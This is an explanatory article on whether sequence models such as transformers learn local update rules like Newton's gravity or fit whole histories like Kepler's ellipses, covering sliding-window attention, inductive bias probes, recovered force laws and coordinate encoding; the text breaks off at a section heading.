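# Architectural constraints that make sequence models learn local rules instead of fitting whole histories

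## What it means for a sequence model to use a local rule

A sequence model is a computer program that takes observations in order and predicts the next one. The observations may be words, the positions of a planet on successive nights, or the rows of a cellular automaton (a line of cells that all change together according to one fixed rule). Most of today's large sequence models, including the language models behind chat assistants, are transformers, which are neural networks that can use every earlier observation to predict the next one.

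With that freedom, a model can work out the system's current state and apply a short rule that carries it one step forward, or it can find a pattern that fits the whole record and continue that pattern. Astronomy has used both approaches. In 1609 Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and in 1687 Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that acts on the planet at every instant. Kepler's laws predicted the planets well enough, but Newton's also covered cannonballs, tides and satellite launches, according to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025). That wider range is why anyone hoping to do science with neural networks cares whether a network has learned a local rule or a pattern that fits the whole record.

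In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu and co-authors concluded from the comparison that for AI to develop from a predictor into a scientist, people must constrain its architecture so that it looks for "simple, local mechanisms rather than complex global histories". This thesis makes two claims. The first is that the constraint makes the network compute a local rule, and the second is that a network with the local rule will work in situations unlike its training data. Their own experiment, in which they reduced the number of past positions a transformer received, bears on the first claim. They offered the second as speculation. The first could hold without the second, because a network might compute gravity correctly on familiar orbits and still get it wrong at a distance from the star that never occurred in training.

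### How a transformer makes a prediction

A transformer first turns each observation into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention updates the vector at every position with information from earlier positions, and then a small network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) transforms each vector separately. Attention is the only step that mixes positions, so any use of the past has to go through it (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026, *Thinking Outside the Box*). After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the vector at the latest position. In a language model, the prediction is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word); in a model of a planet, it can be two coordinates. Training adjusts the model's weights until the predictions fit the data.

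Attention itself is a weighted average. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update position $t$, it compares $q_t$ with the keys of the positions it may read, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and averages the values:

$$o_t=\sum_{j}\alpha_{t,j}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{t,j}=\frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{d})},$$

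where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. In ordinary causal attention both sums run over every position from 1 to $t$. In sliding-window attention they start at $t-w+1$, so the layer reads only the latest $w$ positions. The usual motive for the window has nothing to do with physics: for a sequence of $N$ items, as *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) explains, it lowers the cost of attention from the order of $N^2$ to the order of $Nw$.

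### Two ways to predict an orbit

Put a star at the origin and let $r(t)$ be the position of a planet that moves around it. Newton's law of gravitation gives the planet's acceleration as $a(r)=-GM\,r/|r|^3$, with $G$ the gravitational constant and $M$ the mass of the star. Suppose an astronomer records the position at intervals of $\Delta t$. The local way to predict the next one is

$$r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2r(t)-r(t-\Delta t)+\Delta t^2\,a(r(t)).$$

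The first two terms continue the last displacement in a straight line, and the third bends the line toward the star. This update is called the Störmer–Verlet method, and it needs only the two latest positions. According to Hairer, Lubich and Wanner (2003), in *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method*, Newton used an equivalent construction in the *Principia* to prove Kepler's law that the line from sun to planet sweeps equal areas in equal times.

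Set $GM=1$ and $\Delta t=0.2$, and take a planet on a circle of radius 1, now at $(1,0)$ and moving straight up at speed 1. Its acceleration is $(-1,0)$. Starting from this position and velocity, the method gives $x=1-\tfrac12(0.04)=0.9800$ and $y=0.2$. The planet's true position is $(\cos 0.2,\ \sin 0.2)$, or $(0.98007,\ 0.19867)$. The two-position formula also gives $x=0.9800$ if the earlier point is the one the method itself would have produced, $(0.98,-0.2)$, since $2-0.98-0.04=0.98$. With the exact earlier point it gives 0.97993, which is slightly worse. (This sort of discrepancy is harmless but confusing if one tries to reproduce the number.)

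A forecast of several steps, called a rollout, feeds each prediction back in as if it were an observation. The next step from $(1,0)$ and $(0.98,0.2)$ gives $(0.9208,\ 0.3920)$, while the true position is $(0.9211,\ 0.3894)$, so the error in $y$ has roughly doubled. How fast such errors grow depends on the rule. The textbook chapter *Examples and Numerical Experiments* shows an orbit computed by Störmer–Verlet that keeps its elliptical shape over 4,000 steps while the ellipse slowly turns. With Euler's simplest method, which updates position and velocity using only their current rates of change, the planet spirals outward even when the steps are a hundred times smaller.

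The global way starts from the shape. Every ellipse with the star at one focus satisfies

$$|r|=\frac{p}{1+e\cos(\varphi-\varphi_0)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the planet's angle, $e$ says how elongated the ellipse is, $p$ sets its size and $\varphi_0$ its orientation. Take reciprocals and the equation becomes $1/|r| = A + B\cos\varphi + C\sin\varphi$, with three unknown constants that enter linearly. Three past positions therefore fix the curve, and a hundred positions fix it with most of the measurement error averaged away. Kepler's equal-area law then tells how far along the curve the planet will have moved. For the circle above, the fit gives $A=1$ and $B=C=0$, and the predicted position is exactly $(0.98007,\ 0.19867)$.

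A Keplerian model infers the shape of the orbit and continues the curve, while a Newtonian model computes the present force and steps the motion forward. The Keplerian model is more accurate in this example, and noise increases its advantage. If each recorded coordinate has an independent error of size $\sigma$, the straight-line part of the Newtonian model's local update has an error of $\sqrt5\,\sigma$, more than twice as large. Training that rewards only accuracy can therefore easily favour the Keplerian model.

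Another question is whether attention can compute the local update at all. In *Attention can't exactly simulate uniform linear motion*, Liu removed gravity and tried to teach one attention layer the rule $x_{t+1}=2x_t-x_{t-1}$. Attention weights are always positive, so with fixed weights both positions enter the average with the same sign, while the rule needs $+2$ and $-1$. The smallest network that worked got around this by varying its weights with the input, and reached a mean squared error of about $10^{-3}$. Liu suspected that deeper transformers would also only approximate the rule. That seems too pessimistic, because a standard transformer layer has a residual connection, which adds each position's old vector to the output of attention. The layer can therefore combine three times the current position with minus twice the plain average of the two positions, which gives exactly $2x_t-x_{t-1}$.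 The normalisation steps in full-size models complicate the arithmetic, but they don't prevent the layer from producing the required signs.

### State, Markov order and inductive bias

The state of a system is the smallest set of quantities that, once known, makes the rest of the history irrelevant to predicting the future. For a planet moving in a plane around a star of known mass, the state is four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The Markov order is the number of most recent observations needed before older ones add nothing to the prediction, and it depends on what the observer records. If the observer records only positions, the order is two, because two positions a short time apart are enough to work out the velocity. If the observer records both position and velocity, the order is one. If the star's mass varies from system to system and is not recorded, even two positions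 are too few.

For the orbit case, a world model can be defined narrowly as an internal state and update rule that a model uses to predict how its environment changes. Researchers use the term much more loosely. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what the term means and distinguishes people who want a world model to understand a system from people who want one to generate its future. The paper puts understanding first and treats rollouts as a way to test it. The contrast between Kepler and Newton in the orbit case is a simple example of this disagreement.

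The ellipse is also a state. Its size, elongation and orientation, plus the planet's place on it, again make four numbers, which one can calculate from the planet's position and velocity at a single instant. With $GM=1$, the energy $E=\tfrac12|v|^2-1/|r|$ and the angular momentum $L=xv_y-yv_x$ determine the elongation through $e^2=1+2EL^2$. A planet at $(1,0)$ with velocity $(0,1)$ has $E=-\tfrac12$ and $L=1$, so $e=0$ and the orbit is a circle. A Keplerian model could therefore in principle work from two positions without storing the whole past, and a Newtonian model that received a hundred positions could use only two of them.

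Cutting the history therefore acts, if it works, as an inductive bias toward computing forces and doesn't guarantee that the network will compute them. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learning system prefer some explanations over others that fit the same data. A network that sees a hundred noisy positions benefits from averaging them into an ellipse. With only two positions there is hardly anything to average, and fitting an ellipse is just an indirect way to predict the next one. Inductive biases can also come from the input format or from noise added in training, and they can be unintentional, as when a designer introduces one by choosing a transformer with full attention.

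### Context length and attention window

Locality in time can mean a limit on either context length or the attention window. Context length is the number of past observations a model receives, while the attention window is the number of past positions that one attention layer can read. Liu's *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* treats the two as the same when it describes the switch to local attention as "(i.e., reduce the context length)". They are equivalent only in a network with a single layer.

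The reason is that the second layer reads vectors, and the first layer has already mixed older material into them. Take a window of $w=2$. After one layer the vector at position 10 depends on observations 9 and 10. The second layer combines it with the vector at position 9, which depends on observations 8 and 9, so the result depends on 8, 9 and 10. Each layer extends the reach by $w-1$, and $L$ layers reach

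$$L(w-1)+1$$

positions, counting the current one. *LT2* (2026) proves the count by exactly this induction, for a network that applies the same layer repeatedly. Twelve layers with a window of 2 can thus draw on 13 observations. With a window of 10 they can draw on 109, which would cover a full history of a hundred planetary positions with room to spare.

The formula gives the furthest distance that information could travel, but not how much of it arrives. DeLise and Cromelin measured some of this in five pretrained language models. They put a secret code into a text, followed it with filler, and let each model keep only the keys and values of the latest 512 positions. The model had computed these while older text was still within reach, so they might contain traces of the code. At the end the model had to pick the code from four candidates, where guessing gives 25%. When the code was two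 positions outside the final window, and no longer directly readable, Mistral 7B was correct 97% of the time and Muse Glimmer 100%, against 32% for the smallest Qwen model. In a variant with a longer introductory phrase, the first two still scored 89% and 96% with the code ten positions outside. Both models have sliding windows in their published designs, so perhaps training with a window teaches a network to pass information along. The test cannot settle that, because the five models also differ in size and training data, and it shows this only for a short distance beyond the 512-position window.

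The signal fades over longer distances. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective reach stays on the order of one window however many layers are stacked, because each averaging step dilutes old information and the residual connections make its share decay exponentially. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) also describes an effective reach that grows much more slowly than the number of layers and favours recent tokens, but it relies on the same analysis and so adds little independent support. Effective reach may be the more useful concept for ordinary text. For orbits, though, a network trained to predict smooth motion to several decimal places could use even a faint signal, so the only reliable way to keep a model from using old observations is not to supply them.

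### Locality in time, in space and between objects

"Local" can mean several things, one of which is temporal locality, where the next state depends only on the immediate past. A cellular automaton is local in space, because each cell's next colour depends only on the cell and its near neighbours. There is also locality between objects, where each object is affected by few others. In a scene with a dozen rolling balls, for example, a ball's motion depends on the ball it is hitting at that moment and usually on no other, wherever the others are.

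A system can be local in one way but not in others. Newton's update for a planet is fully local in time, but gravity in his theory acts at any distance, and in a system of several planets every body pulls on every other. A short context suits such a system, but a restriction to nearby bodies would leave out the sun's pull on distant planets. The cellular automaton is local in both time and space. A constraint therefore helps only if it matches the way the system is local, and whoever imposes it has to know or guess that much beforehand.

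### Why accurate predictions leave the rule undecided

A good Keplerian model and a good Newtonian model predict the same positions on undisturbed orbits, so accuracy on those orbits cannot distinguish them. Even rules that make different predictions can agree for a while. Hairer and colleagues compare Störmer–Verlet with another standard method, due to Runge, on an elongated orbit. The first step is identical in both, but over many steps Runge's method drifts badly away from the true path. Long rollouts can therefore expose a faulty rule, but they do not help to choose between Kepler's and Newton's rules, because both are correct for a lone planet.

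Poor predictions can also have more than one explanation. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, and the street map they reconstructed from one model's outputs bore little resemblance to the city. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later examined the same network and found an accurate internal map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the network's activations whether the taxi was there. The model's illegal turns came mostly from errors in tracking the taxi's position on the map. They conclude that a model's behaviour isn't enough to determine the mechanism behind it.

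The most common tool for examining a network's internals is the linear probe, a linear regression from the network's activations to a quantity of interest, such as the force on the planet. Its score, $R^2$, is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. A high score means that the quantity is easy to read from the activations, but not that the network specifically computed it or uses it. If all the training orbits were circles of radius 1, for example, the force would be exactly $-r$, and a probe applied to the raw input coordinates would score 1 before the network had computed anything. Varied orbits weaken this shortcut, but over a narrow range of distances force remains close to a linear function of position, so a score of 0.9 needs a baseline for comparison.

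Intervention gives stronger evidence. Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi's encoded position so that the network would act as if the taxi were next to its destination, then checked whether the next move led to the goal from there. This worked in at least one scene for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, so the network uses its map to choose moves. The inductive bias probe instead tests how a model learns. Researchers fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on small synthetic tasks and check whether it extrapolates according to a proposed state, for instance by treating two situations with the same position and velocity alike.

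The difference between the rules should be clearest when conditions change. Suppose a passing body gives the planet at $(1,0)$ a push that raises its speed from 1 to 1.1. Its new orbit is an ellipse with $e=0.21$. Neither model can foresee the push. After one more observation, the two latest positions both lie on the new orbit and the local rule is right again, while a fit to the last hundred positions is still mostly a fit to the old orbit. A better curve-fitter would notice the break and discard the old points, so this is an advantage of the simple local rule over the simple global one. With several heavy bodies, there may be no fixed curve to fit. Liu makes this point about chaotic motion, where the geometric approach fails but Newton's equations still apply, and therefore proposes training on more varied systems, so that only the general rule fits them all. This remedy needs no change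 of architecture.

However, a short context does not show whether the network has learned the right $a(r)$. A transformer trained only on planets at distances between 0.5 and 2 can learn a local rule from two positions at a time that matches the inverse-square pull over that range but may be wrong at a distance of 10.

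## A transformer that predicted orbits but not forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation, which the orbits obey. The model received a long record of each planet's positions and no other physics. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when they fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet, the forces were wrong and followed no recognisable law. They concluded that the model had learned piecemeal rules of thumb. The failure is well documented, but the conclusion rests partly on a new kind of test whose scores are hard to interpret.

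### The simulated solar systems

Each simulated system had one star and between one and ten planets, at average distances from 0.3 to 42 AU (one AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun). The elongation of the orbits followed the pattern astronomers have found in planets around other stars. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny next to the star's. Every planet in the training data therefore stayed on a fixed ellipse, and the simulation calculated its position at each time by solving Kepler's equation.

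Each training sequence listed the coordinates of all the bodies at one moment, then at the next, up to 1,000 observations. With ten planets, that covers about a hundred moments. The moments were six months apart in half of the sequences and a week apart in the other half, and a marker at the start indicated the interval. Vafa and colleagues divided the coordinate range from −50 to 50 AU into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU or two million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate token. They also tried continuous coordinates, but the bins worked better.

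The transformer had 12 layers and 109 million parameters, and trained on ten million sequences, or 20 billion tokens. Its forecasts on new systems reached an $R^2$ above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that predicts each planet stays in place. A hundred steps ahead, the error was still about 1,000 times smaller, although the uncertainty on that error is nearly as large as the error itself.

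### How the inductive bias probe works

A hundred examples never fully determine a function, so how a learner extrapolates from them depends on its inductive bias. A physicist who knows that masses, positions and velocities determine a planet's motion will expect a new physical quantity to depend on them too. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a sequence model with a Newtonian world model should extrapolate the same way, and they built the inductive bias probe to test this.

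In the simplest version, the tester proposes a state for every input and gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, so that all inputs in one state share a label. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the model on a small sample of labelled inputs, then starts again with new random labels and a fresh copy. (Vafa and colleagues used 100 such tasks with 100 examples each.) Finally, every copy labels the same held-out inputs. Write $\phi(x)$ for the proposed state of input $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the answer from the copy that trained on dataset $D$. The probe produces two scores:

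$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\,\big|\,\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big],$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\,\big|\,\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big].$$

R-IB, the inductive bias toward respecting state, is high when the model gives the same answer for inputs in the same state. D-IB, the inductive bias toward distinguishing state, is high when the model often gives different answers for inputs in different states.

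A small example is a counter that starts at position 1 on a line and moves one step right (R) or left (L). The inputs are four lists of moves: A is R, B is RRL, C is RR and D is RRRL. A and B end at position 2, while C and D end at position 3. The tester fine-tunes on A and D alone, once for each of the four ways to label the two positions. A learner that goes by position will copy A's label to B and D's label to C. A learner that looks only at the last move will copy A's label to C, since both end in R, and D's label to B, since both end in L.

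| Learner | Answers for A, B, C, D in the four tasks | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by position | 0000, 0011, 1100, 1111 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Goes by the last move | 0000, 0101, 1010, 1111 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always answers 0 | 0000 every time | 1 | 0 |

The learner that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB, so the probe needs both scores. Even the ideal learner gets a D-IB of only 0.5, because two positions receive the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 means no better than an uninformative model.

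The state of an orbit is six continuous numbers: the two masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. The target of each task is a random weighted sum of these numbers, and the probe measures how far apart the transformer's predictions for two inputs are, averaged over all the tasks. Vafa and colleagues compare this with an oracle, a linear regression or very small neural network that receives the six numbers directly. If the transformer extrapolated from the Newtonian state, its predictions would be close for the same pairs of inputs as the oracle's. Instead, it gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

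This test was partly unfair, since a planet's own mass has no effect on its path in these simulations, so no model could have inferred that mass. In a follow-up that partly fixed this, Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on ten million systems of two bodies with comparable masses, and included two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning. The transformer still matched the oracle poorly.

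### The recovered force laws

In the most direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the force itself. They used the eight planets of our solar system, supplied the true force vector at 1% of the observations, and compared the model's predictions with the truth at the rest. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit had length one. This removes the masses from the problem and leaves a vector that points toward the sun, with a length that depends only on the ratio of the planet's distance to its closest approach. The model still predicted these vectors poorly. A simple oracle that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar true state did well, so the few labels were enough for a learner with access to the true state.

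They then repeated the experiment on 10,000 two-body systems, this time using only the strength of the force, without the scaling. The fine-tuning data included two labelled observations from each test system, and they used only test points that resembled the training data. To find the law the predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search could combine the two masses and the distance $r$ through addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines. They ran it on five random samples of the predictions and called each sample a galaxy.

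| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| Galaxy 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of the five formulas contains both masses, and three leave out the distance. Those three also give a force that varies little. The cosine of a number between −1 and 1 lies between 0.54 and 1, so the strongest force is less than twice the weakest. Under Newton's law, the pull on a planet at 0.3 AU is 19,600 times as strong as on the same planet at 42 AU. The same search recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

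Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample, which seems to read too much into the formulas. All five samples came from one fine-tuned model with the same weights. A search that has to return a formula will return one even when nothing fits, and five random draws from the same bad predictions can easily produce five different formulas. The safer conclusion is that no short law describes the model's forces. For the follow-up model with two comparable masses, the search returned $m_1e^{-r}$, which is also wrong but does at least weaken with distance.

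### Lattices and Othello

The orbit experiment tested only one architecture, so it can't show whether the transformer itself caused the failure. For two simpler worlds, Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with two recurrent networks (a plain RNN and an LSTM) and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2). These four models carry a fixed-size summary from one step to the next, update it with each new token, and don't use attention.

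The first world is a lattice, a line of up to five positions on which a walker moves left, moves right or stays for 100 steps. The second is the board game Othello, where the input is the list of squares played so far and the state is the full 8×8 board. After training on next-move prediction, every model's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time on the five-position lattice and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello. The table gives the probe scores before and after this training.

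| Model | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

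On the lattice, the trained transformer has the lowest score in both columns. This fits the idea that architecture matters. The walker's position is a running total, which a recurrent network can update with each move, whereas a transformer has to compute it from a list of up to 100 moves. But the models also differed in depth (the RNN and LSTM had two layers here and the transformer twelve), and the ranking changes on Othello, where the transformer has the highest R-IB of the five trained models. Vafa and colleagues write that every model does worse on Othello than on the lattice, but their figures support this only for D-IB.

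The strangest result came from the untrained transformer, whose R-IB was as high as the trained transformer's and whose D-IB was much higher. A model can therefore get a respectable score without a world model. A plausible explanation is that attention with random weights roughly averages its inputs and so mostly ignores their order. Two Othello openings that lead to the same board must have filled the same squares, so a model that ignores order would treat them alike without having learned any rules.

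The trained transformer was nevertheless far better at new tasks, an improvement that the probe scores had not indicated. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned each model to judge which colour had more pieces on the board, and training on games raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96%. On two similar tasks, accuracy rose from 86% to 97% and from 97% to nearly 100%.

The correlations that Vafa and colleagues report do not support their claim that models with better probe scores transfer better. They give values of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between a combined score and accuracy on the three tasks, but these values are unsigned. Recomputing them from the published scores of all ten models, trained and untrained, gives correlations of the same size but negative, so higher combined scores went with lower accuracy. Much of this is due to the untrained RNN. The combined score is R-IB divided by (1 −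 D-IB), and that model's D-IB of 0.99 raises its score to about 23, while no other model's score exceeds 5.

There is better evidence about what the models used in place of the full state. All five were more likely to confuse states that allow the same next moves, such as the middle positions of the lattice, which all allow the same three, or different Othello boards with the same legal moves. For the transformer on Othello, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructions often had wrong pieces but exactly the right legal moves. Training had rewarded only predicting the next move, and the models seem to have kept about as much of the board as this required.

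### Three language models in 2025

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small version of the force test on three commercial language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting the sun and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the missing values without revealing that they were forces. Most of the answers for the five solar systems were poor, and symbolic regression again failed to recover Newton's law.

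This is weak evidence even about those models. In the sample prompt that Vafa and colleagues print, the inverse-square force is only 11% stronger at the last position than at the first, and many laws are hard to tell apart over so narrow a range. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### What a low score can mean

Because the probe doesn't measure a model's activations, a transformer could encode a planet's position and velocity accurately and still score low if, after fine-tuning on 100 examples, it relied on some other feature that happened to fit them. Beckmann and colleagues found something comparable in the taxi model, which made illegal turns despite having an accurate internal map. The scores also depend on how the tester sets up the tasks. On Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.86 for R-IB and 0.36 for D-IB with 10 fine-tuning examples per task, and 0.58 and 0.85 with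 500.

The result also depends on the proposed state, which the tester has to supply. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. For a star of known mass, the ellipse is equivalent to the Newtonian state, so R-IB and D-IB, which depend only on which inputs share a state, could not distinguish a Keplerian model from a Newtonian one. The continuous version that Vafa and colleagues used for orbits can distinguish them, but only because its tasks are weighted sums of Newtonian quantities. A model that stored the ellipse would have to learn a complicated conversion from 100 examples, and would probably score badly. The low score is good evidence that the transformer had no Newtonian state in a form it could readily use. But it doesn't rule out a Keplerian world model, so it doesn't establish that the transformer had only rules of thumb.

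It also doesn't show that transformers can't learn forces. Vafa told MIT that the question was whether foundation models (models trained on one broad prediction task and then adapted to others) have made the leap from predictions to world models, not whether they are capable of it. In their lay summary for the conference, Vafa and colleagues were less careful and wrote that such models are so far "not capable" of the transition. Their evidence on orbits comes from one architecture with one way of encoding positions. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and co-authors examined the released model and blamed that encoding, because its 7,000 bins start out as unrelated tokens and a model that can't tell which positions are close together has no reliable way to compute a distance, let alone a force.

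## Repairing the inputs: coordinates and noise

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn, Ganguli and Tolias, ICML 2026) tests whether a transformer learns forces when it can use only the immediate past. The test would mean little if the model couldn't locate the planet, so the paper first makes two repairs. The first, spatial smoothness, gives the model an accurate map of space. The second, spatial stability, keeps small errors from ruining its forecasts. Together the repairs greatly improve the forecasts, but they do not produce a Newtonian model.

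### What binning hides

Vafa and colleagues encode a coordinate $x$ as a bin number, $k=\lfloor (x/50+1)\cdot 3500\rfloor$. A planet at $x=1.01$ AU falls in bin 3570, one at 1.02 AU in bin 3571, and one at −40 AU in bin 700. The transformer replaces each bin number with an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that is random before training. Random vectors with that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so bin 3570 starts out no more similar to bin 3571 than to bin 700.

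Training can bring neighbouring bins together only indirectly, through their tendency to occur at similar points in similar orbits. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among tokens, depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct bin. It therefore penalises probability placed on the bin next door as much as probability placed on the far side of the solar system.

Liu and co-authors looked for the map in the orbit model that Vafa and colleagues had released. They used a linear probe on the embeddings to predict each bin's $x$ and $y$ coordinates, with an $R^2$ of about 0.86 for both. The bins cover 100 AU evenly, so their positions have a standard deviation of 28.9 AU. An $R^2$ of 0.86 therefore still leaves a typical error of about 11 AU ($\sqrt{0.14}\times 28.9$), which is more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. When they plotted a circular orbit using the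 probe's predicted positions, the points formed four fuzzy clouds, one per quadrant, instead of a circle.

To compute gravity, a model needs the distance $r=\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$ and then $1/r^2$. If it places a planet 11 AU away from its true position at 1 AU from the sun, the computed pull is at least a hundred times too weak. Liu and co-authors call the poor map a "deal breaker" for this reason, but that is somewhat too strong, because they probed only the embeddings and concede that the model could store a better map in nonlinear form. The model's one-step predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, so some of its layers must distinguish positions much more finely than 11 AU. The encoding made forces hard to compute, which may be enough to explain why training didn't find them.

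In their ICML abstract, they go further and call smoothness necessary "for any world model to be learned". The taxi model from the opening section is a counterexample, because it was trained on ordinary tokens and Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate street map in it. The claim is more plausible for continuous space, which has far more positions to arrange.

Even a small map can be hard to learn. In *Bigram 4*, Liu trained a network on a random walk around a circle of 29 points, where each step leads to one of the two neighbouring points. The network could have solved the task perfectly by arranging its embeddings in a circle and using two matrices to rotate them one place in either direction. None of six runs from random starting weights learned this circular arrangement.

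Liu then fixed the matrices in advance. With matrices that left every embedding unchanged, most runs recovered the circle but predicted badly, because the model always rated the current point as the most likely next one. With matrices that reversed every embedding, the perplexity was 2.01. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave the model as uncertain as it is, so the ideal here is 2.) But the points were in the wrong order, with point 9 opposite its neighbours 8 and 10. Starting with the matrices that change nothing and letting training adjust them worked. The embeddings settled first, and the perplexity then fell from 4.14 to 2.

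### How many bins the data can support

To measure how the map depends on the number of bins, Liu and co-authors switched from orbits to a point that swings back and forth along a line, $x=A\sin(\omega t+\varphi)$. They divided the range from −1 to 1 into $V$ bins, trained a two-layer transformer on $D$ tokens, and applied the same linear probe. The part of the map that the probe couldn't recover followed

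$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

The map gets better with more data and worse with more bins. At $D=100{,}000$, the formula gives about 0.0006 for 128 bins and 0.009 for 1,024 bins, about 16 times as much. Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and co-authors fitted this law on 64 to 1,024 bins and 64 to 1,024 trajectories of 100 tokens each, with embeddings of length 32. It fits very well within that range but does not extrapolate. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, the size of the original orbit experiment, the formula gives a $1-R^2$ of about one ten-millionth, while the released model's was 0.14. Orbits are not sine waves, but a gap of more than a millionfold means that the law breaks down somewhere between those scales. They saw signs of this on the sine waves themselves, where improvement slowed markedly with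 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens.

Lengthening the embeddings improved the map only up to about eight numbers. With 7,000 bins, increasing their length from 32 to 768 may even have made the map worse, but reducing the number of bins to 128 improved it dramatically.

The probe's scores are inflated for small vocabularies. A linear regression with 32 coefficients can fit 64 random embeddings with an $R^2$ of about 0.5 by chance, if it is scored on the same bins it was fitted to, as the published formula implies. But this can explain only about a factor of two, while the law gives a factor of 40 between 64 and 1,024 bins. Liu and co-authors also report the best map from each training run, because on small datasets the map got worse again as the model began to overfit.

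Fewer bins also mean coarser positions. If 128 bins covered the 100 AU of the original experiment, each would be 0.78 AU wide, and a planet on the Earth's orbit would pass through only a few of them in a year. The best number of bins for forecasting is intermediate, and it rises with the amount of data.

### Predicting coordinates directly

The simpler remedy is to drop the bins. The model then receives $x$ and $y$ as ordinary numbers, so the map is already in its input, and it outputs two numbers as its prediction. Training minimises the squared distance to the true position, so a near miss costs less than a wide one. This is regression, whereas choosing among bins is classification. (Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept 7,000 bins and looked for improvements elsewhere.)

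The switch changes the inputs and outputs together, so it can't show which one matters. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Alignment Tax*, changed only the output. He trained small networks on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, with values sorted into 256 bins, and measured how much the arrangement of their internal vectors shifted when he disturbed 1% of the inputs. Replacing classification with regression reduced this distortion from 0.096 to 0.034 in a transformer and from 0.072 to 0.0085 in a hybrid network, although the inputs were still binned. The training target therefore affects the arrangement too. The classifiers still reproduced the system's rate of chaotic divergence to within 3%, so the distortion did not prevent them from capturing that feature of the motion.

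A model given exact coordinates must still learn the rule for using them. In *Physics 1*, Liu's post on straight-line motion, the attention layer received positions as plain numbers, but it failed to learn the rule when it was only as wide as its three-dimensional input. It succeeded once Liu widened the vectors to 20 numbers. The smallest successful model learned only after Liu scaled the data down by a factor of ten.

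For the orbit comparison, Liu and co-authors built a simpler dataset than the original. One planet orbits a star fixed at the origin, with $GM=1$, an average distance between 0.5 and 2, and an eccentricity of up to 0.8. Each record contains 100 positions at time intervals of 0.2, which cover between one and nine revolutions. The model received the first 50 positions and had to generate the other 50. Plain regression predicted the first few accurately, but its errors soon grew, and the predicted planet often plunged into the star or flew off to infinity.

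### Why small errors grow

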